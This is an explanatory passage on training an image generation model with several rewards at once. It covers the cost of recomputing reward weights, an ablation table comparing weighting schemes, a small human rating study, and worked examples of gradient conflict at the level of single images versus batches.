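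Computing five separate gradients at every step slowed training to 56% of its speed with a weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues therefore find new weights only every ten steps, smooth them over time and reuse them in between. While the weights are fixed, one backward pass on the weighted score gives the same update as five separate passes. This brings training back to 97% of its speed with a weighted sum, but nine of every ten updates follow a weighted sum and are not guaranteed to improve every reward.

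The ablations suggest that good weights matter more than removing conflict at each update. In the table, higher is better throughout.

| Training method | Objects and positions (GenEval) | Legible text | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards, then score images | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| Score each reward separately, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
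| New weights at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |
| New weights every ten steps, smoothed | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.283 | 0.355 |

Recomputing the weights at every step did worse on all five rewards than reusing smoothed weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the noisy estimate a single mini-batch gives of which rewards need more weight. In a blind study, 20 people rated the quality of images from the full method at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 2.79 for the weighted sum.

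The gradients of two rewards can conflict over a training batch even when they don't conflict on any single image. Suppose one image contributes a gradient of (1, 0) for legible text and zero for beauty, while another contributes zero for text and (−0.8, 0.6) for beauty. The batch gradients for the two rewards then have a cosine of −0.8.

Two rewards' gradients can also agree when averaged over a batch even though they conflict on every image. For example, if the two rewards have gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1) on one image, and (−2, 1) and (2, 1) on another, their cosine is −0.6 on each image. But both batch averages are (0, 1), so the cosine between the averages is 1.

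Training can reduce conflict between rewards that apply to different images, because a network can learn to respond differently to a request for a poster and a request for a cat. But rewards for "sad" and "happy" on the same portrait still favor different mouths, so a model trained on both has to learn some compromise.
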